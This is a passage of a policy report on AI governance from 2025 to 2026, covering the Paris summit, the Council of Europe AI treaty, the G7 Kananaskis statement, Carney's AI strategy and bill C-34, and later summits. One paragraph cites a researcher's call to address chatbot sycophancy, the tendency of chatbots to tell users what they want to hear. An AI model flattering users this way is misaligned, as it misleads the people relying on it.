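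Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are not on the Paris list either. In 2023 Britain had worked to get China to sign alongside the United States, but in Paris China signed without either of them.

### The AI treaty

Canada also signed a treaty that day, which can become law. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, had drawn it up with Canada's help. The foreign minister, Mélanie Joly, announced the signing in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Japan signed the same day. The US, under President Biden, and Britain had signed in September 2024, five months before they turned down the non-binding Paris statement.

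Countries that join the treaty agree to make rules for how government departments and companies develop and use AI, Hemmadi (2024) explained while Ottawa was still considering it. Future of Good's *As AI use balloons, Canada signs international, legally binding human rights treaty* lists principles the rules must uphold, such as human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and oversight. The rules must cover an AI system from design to retirement, and countries must consider what could go wrong at each stage, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

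The treaty is strictest about public bodies and companies acting for them. For other private companies, each country may apply the treaty's obligations or choose different measures that serve the same purpose. A government could therefore meet its duties with quite light rules for business, which would have suited Trudeau. Countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security.

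A country must ratify the treaty, not just sign it, before it is bound to carry it out. Canada had not ratified it by June 2026, the date of the latest entry in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

### Did the summit neglect safety?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted more urgency about the risks of AI and the economic upheaval he expected it to cause. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London had similar complaints. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who was there, was surprised that policymakers seemed to have so little grasp of how soon powerful systems might arrive. Von der Leyen did say that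 some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, but she then moved on to Europe's place in the race.

Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had told French members of parliament on 5 February that the aim was to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) also records her economic goal of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI. She argued that people who understand AI and try it fear it less. At the same hearing, Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, said that countries had barely debated the gap between North and South, even though low-paid workers in the South prepared much of the data.

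Tasioulas, too, welcomed the move away from existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. These are real problems, and some were already hurting people in 2025. Bouverot's point about fear is a less convincing reason to spend less time on safety, because people who are familiar with a chatbot still can't tell whether the next model could help make a weapon.

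The Seoul summit had given innovation and inclusivity the same priority as safety, and sixteen companies still made written promises there about their most dangerous models. A broad agenda therefore also doesn't explain why Paris produced so little on severe risks.

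## What became of his proposals, 2025 to 2026

Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025 and chaired the G7 summit for which Trudeau had drawn up an AI programme. The leaders adopted a statement on "AI for Prosperity" at Kananaskis, Alberta, on 17 June. It covers all three parts of Trudeau's programme: energy for AI, adoption by small firms, and access for poorer countries. The leaders did not promise any new rules for AI companies.

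### Kananaskis: what the G7 kept, added and left out

The leaders of the G7 (2025) kept most of Trudeau's energy plan. They acknowledged that AI would strain their grids, promised to work together on solutions, and wanted AI models and data centres to use less energy. Trudeau had also wanted the electricity to be clean, but the leaders did not use that word. They described the energy systems they wanted as "secure, resilient, and affordable", and did not mention nuclear power, which he had promoted. They referred only to their "respective national and international commitments", which leaves each government free to choose its own fuels.

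The leaders gave the most detail on small firms. In an annex called the AI Adoption Roadmap, they promised to help these firms get computing power, skilled workers and advice. They also planned to prepare a "blueprint" with the OECD, containing policies that governments could copy and examples of businesses that had used AI well. This matches what Trudeau asked for, but the G7 had already committed in 2024, under Italy's presidency, to helping small firms adopt AI, so the idea would probably have been on the agenda without him.

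The help for developing countries was vaguer. The leaders wrote that they heard poorer countries' concerns about being excluded, and promised to invest in locally led projects and share knowledge with local universities. They would do this mostly through existing schemes, including Current AI, the foundation France had launched in Paris. The work with universities would be voluntary, and only "interested" members planned to strengthen a group that funds AI projects in developing countries.

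The main addition was AI in government, which the leaders put first on their list. Canada launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge" to find ways around the obstacles public bodies face in adopting AI. A new network of government experts would draw up a catalogue of open-source tools for members to share. This was easy to agree on because governments can do it without asking anything of technology companies.

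The G7 leaders did not use Trudeau's word "guardrails". He had also asked for transparency and accountability, and they used both words, but only about governments' own use of AI. For private companies, they relied on the Hiroshima AI Process, which had produced a voluntary code of conduct under Japan's presidency in 2023, and they promised to make its reporting system better known. They also wanted AI that "mitigates negative externalities", meaning harms to outsiders. Apart from the effects of energy use, they did not explain which harms they meant.

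The G7's Kananaskis statement omits Trudeau's complaint about concentrated wealth. It also lacks the Paris statement's line about avoiding market concentration and does not mention disinformation. The United States had refused to sign in Paris, and the G7 text needed American agreement. That may explain the omissions, although Carney's government could also have had its own reasons for them.

The leaders committed no specific sums to any of this. They promised to "sustain" investment in programmes for small firms, which suggests existing budgets more than new ones. The only task with a deadline was a workplan on AI and energy, which ministers had to deliver by the end of 2025.

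### Carney's strategy: "all Canadians" or "only a few"

At home, Carney gave AI its own minister, Evan Solomon. In 2025 the government received more than 11,000 submissions on a national AI strategy and took advice from a task force of 28 experts. This process began more openly than AIDA's did, although consulting people about a strategy is easier than consulting them about the wording of a law.

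Carney launched the strategy, AI for All, at a Toronto hospital in June 2026. He asked whether AI would "improve the lives of all Canadians or benefit only a few", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's transcript, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*. He also praised Hinton, Bengio and Sutton, as Trudeau had.

The question sounds like Trudeau's, but Carney did not say who the few were, while Trudeau had identified them as ultrarich owners of technology companies. Of the dangers Carney described, he spent the most time on Canada's dependence on foreign suppliers for computing, cloud services and data storage. He said foreign companies might obtain Canadians' data and other countries might use AI as a weapon against Canada. He spoke about Canadians and their allies and, unlike Trudeau, did not mention access for poorer countries.

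Only about 12 percent of Canadian businesses were using AI. The Prime Minister's office said the government wants to raise that to 60 percent by 2034, and to add C$200 billion in economic growth and 250,000 AI-related jobs within five years. Carney said just over 150,000 jobs were directly related to AI, so meeting the jobs target would more than double the total.

To get there, the government is putting C$500 million into a regional programme that helps businesses adopt AI and C$700 million into affordable computing for small and medium-sized firms. It has also promised basic AI training for anyone who wants it, an AI agent for every post-secondary student, and up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people. Another C$200 million will go to AI projects in health care, which might shorten emergency room waits or reduce doctors' paperwork.

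Neither the speech nor the official announcement includes an estimate of how many jobs AI might eliminate, a risk Trudeau had at least raised in Paris. The government's response is training, which is more useful to workers whose jobs change than to those whose jobs disappear.

In Carney's plans, "sovereign" computing means that Canadians control the equipment and Canadian law protects the data. Canada would build at home where possible, otherwise work with allies, and buy from abroad only as a last resort. The plans include a public supercomputer for researchers and businesses, nearly C$350 million for the AI institutes in Montréal, Toronto and Edmonton, and a C$500 million fund to buy shares in promising Canadian AI firms. Carney also wants to link new data centres to the growth of clean energy but, like the G7 leaders, he did not mention nuclear power.

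A Canadian owner can keep the profits from AI just as an American one can, so control over the technology does not determine who benefits. The fund comes closest to sharing those profits, because taxpayers would own part of the companies it backs. Still, C$500 million is small for an AI industry, and the fund will lose money if it chooses bad investments.

The sums in Carney's speech total about C$2.25 billion, slightly less than the C$2.4 billion AI package Trudeau's government announced in 2024. Carney gave no price for the supercomputer, so the full cost must be higher.

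The government will expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute so that it can evaluate models openly and track new risks. Carney gave no figure for the expansion. He named deepfakes, unsafe chatbots, disinformation and threats to privacy as risks. His list is close to Trudeau's and very different from the weapons and loss of control that worried governments at Bletchley Park.

### New bills, but no new AIDA

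Carney also promised new laws, and two bills quickly followed, one on online safety and one on privacy. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that the strategy and both bills arrived in the last two weeks before Parliament's summer break. Six months earlier, the government had also introduced a bill to ban distributing sexual deepfakes without the consent of the person shown.

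The online safety bill, C-34, would do the most to regulate AI. It would create a Digital Safety Act and a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. Companies behind major chatbots would have a duty to act "responsibly", according to *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), a Canadian Press report on paNOW. They would have to reduce the risk of a chatbot giving users harmful content, and have a procedure for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence.

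Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the campaign group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted Ottawa to go further and deal with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*).

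*Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that the government has left dozens of important issues to later regulations. One member of parliament defended this by saying that a complete bill would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist finds implausible. Regulations are easier to update than a law, which matters because the technology changes so fast, and Trudeau himself had worried that rules would be out of date by the time they arrived. But leaving so much to regulations also means that Parliament is voting on duties without knowing how far they will extend.

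Most of the argument in Parliament has been about social media. Large platforms would have to close their services to account holders under 16 until the commission approved their safety plans. The bill also covers hate speech, and critics fear censorship by proxy, because a platform facing fines of millions of dollars may delete too much. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) points out that the bill does not order platforms to remove hate speech. They would have to address it in their safety plans, most likely by no longer recommending it to users. Taylor Owen of McGill University asked Conservative members whether anyone had a constitutional right "to receive amplified information".

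Owen's question is a better reply to the censorship objection than anything in Trudeau's reported remarks, because people can still find a post that a platform stops promoting. It doesn't fully answer the critics, though, because few people will see such a post.

By 5 December 2026, the heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to take up amendments in the new year. The Liberals now have a majority, so C-34 has a better chance of passing than AIDA had.

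The government introduced the privacy bill on 15 June. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data, according to CP24's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026). The government does not appear to have introduced a general AI law to replace AIDA, which would have covered any "high-impact" system. C-34 covers only chatbots and online platforms, so a program that sorts job applications would presumably fall outside it.

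### New Delhi and Geneva

India hosted the fourth summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in the Global South and ended with a declaration and a $200 billion boost for AI, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

The shift towards access and growth went further at the AI Impact Summit than in Paris. The summit's declaration (2026) says that the promise of AI is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity", a sentiment close to Trudeau's. It calls for affordable access to AI for all countries, more open-source applications, training for workers, and systems that use less energy. Its section on "secure and trusted AI" is two short paragraphs, and the word "safety" does not appear in the declaration. Nor does the declaration mention the second International AI Safety Report,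 which had come out shortly before the summit.

The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credits India with widening the agenda after three summits that emphasised frontier risks and guardrails. That is a fair description of Bletchley Park and Seoul, but not of Paris, where the signatories had already given safety only one short paragraph.

The published list of endorsers has 87 countries, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund, compared with 58 countries in Paris. Canada and China are on it, and so are the United States and Britain. The text was easy to sign. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the governments mostly "take note" of charters, platforms and guidelines that others can choose to use.

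Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing the Paris statement, because the New Delhi declaration is no clearer on global governance and contains almost nothing on national security. The United States also signed this time, which supports the view that Britain had stayed out of the Paris statement partly to keep close to the Americans.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading the preparations. The Swiss expect the main event to cost about 6 million francs and say that sponsors will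 have no influence over the agenda.

That gives safety a more prominent place than it had in New Delhi, at least nominally. But "safe use" could mean anything from protecting children to testing whether a model can help make weapons. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister who announced the dates, named surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats, and wants developing countries to take part in AI. Trudeau would have recognised most of that list. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Geneva, in 2028.

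The United States and China have started to discuss AI safety directly. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The two sides agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents, and the US expected them to compare methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government has explained how that would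 work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).
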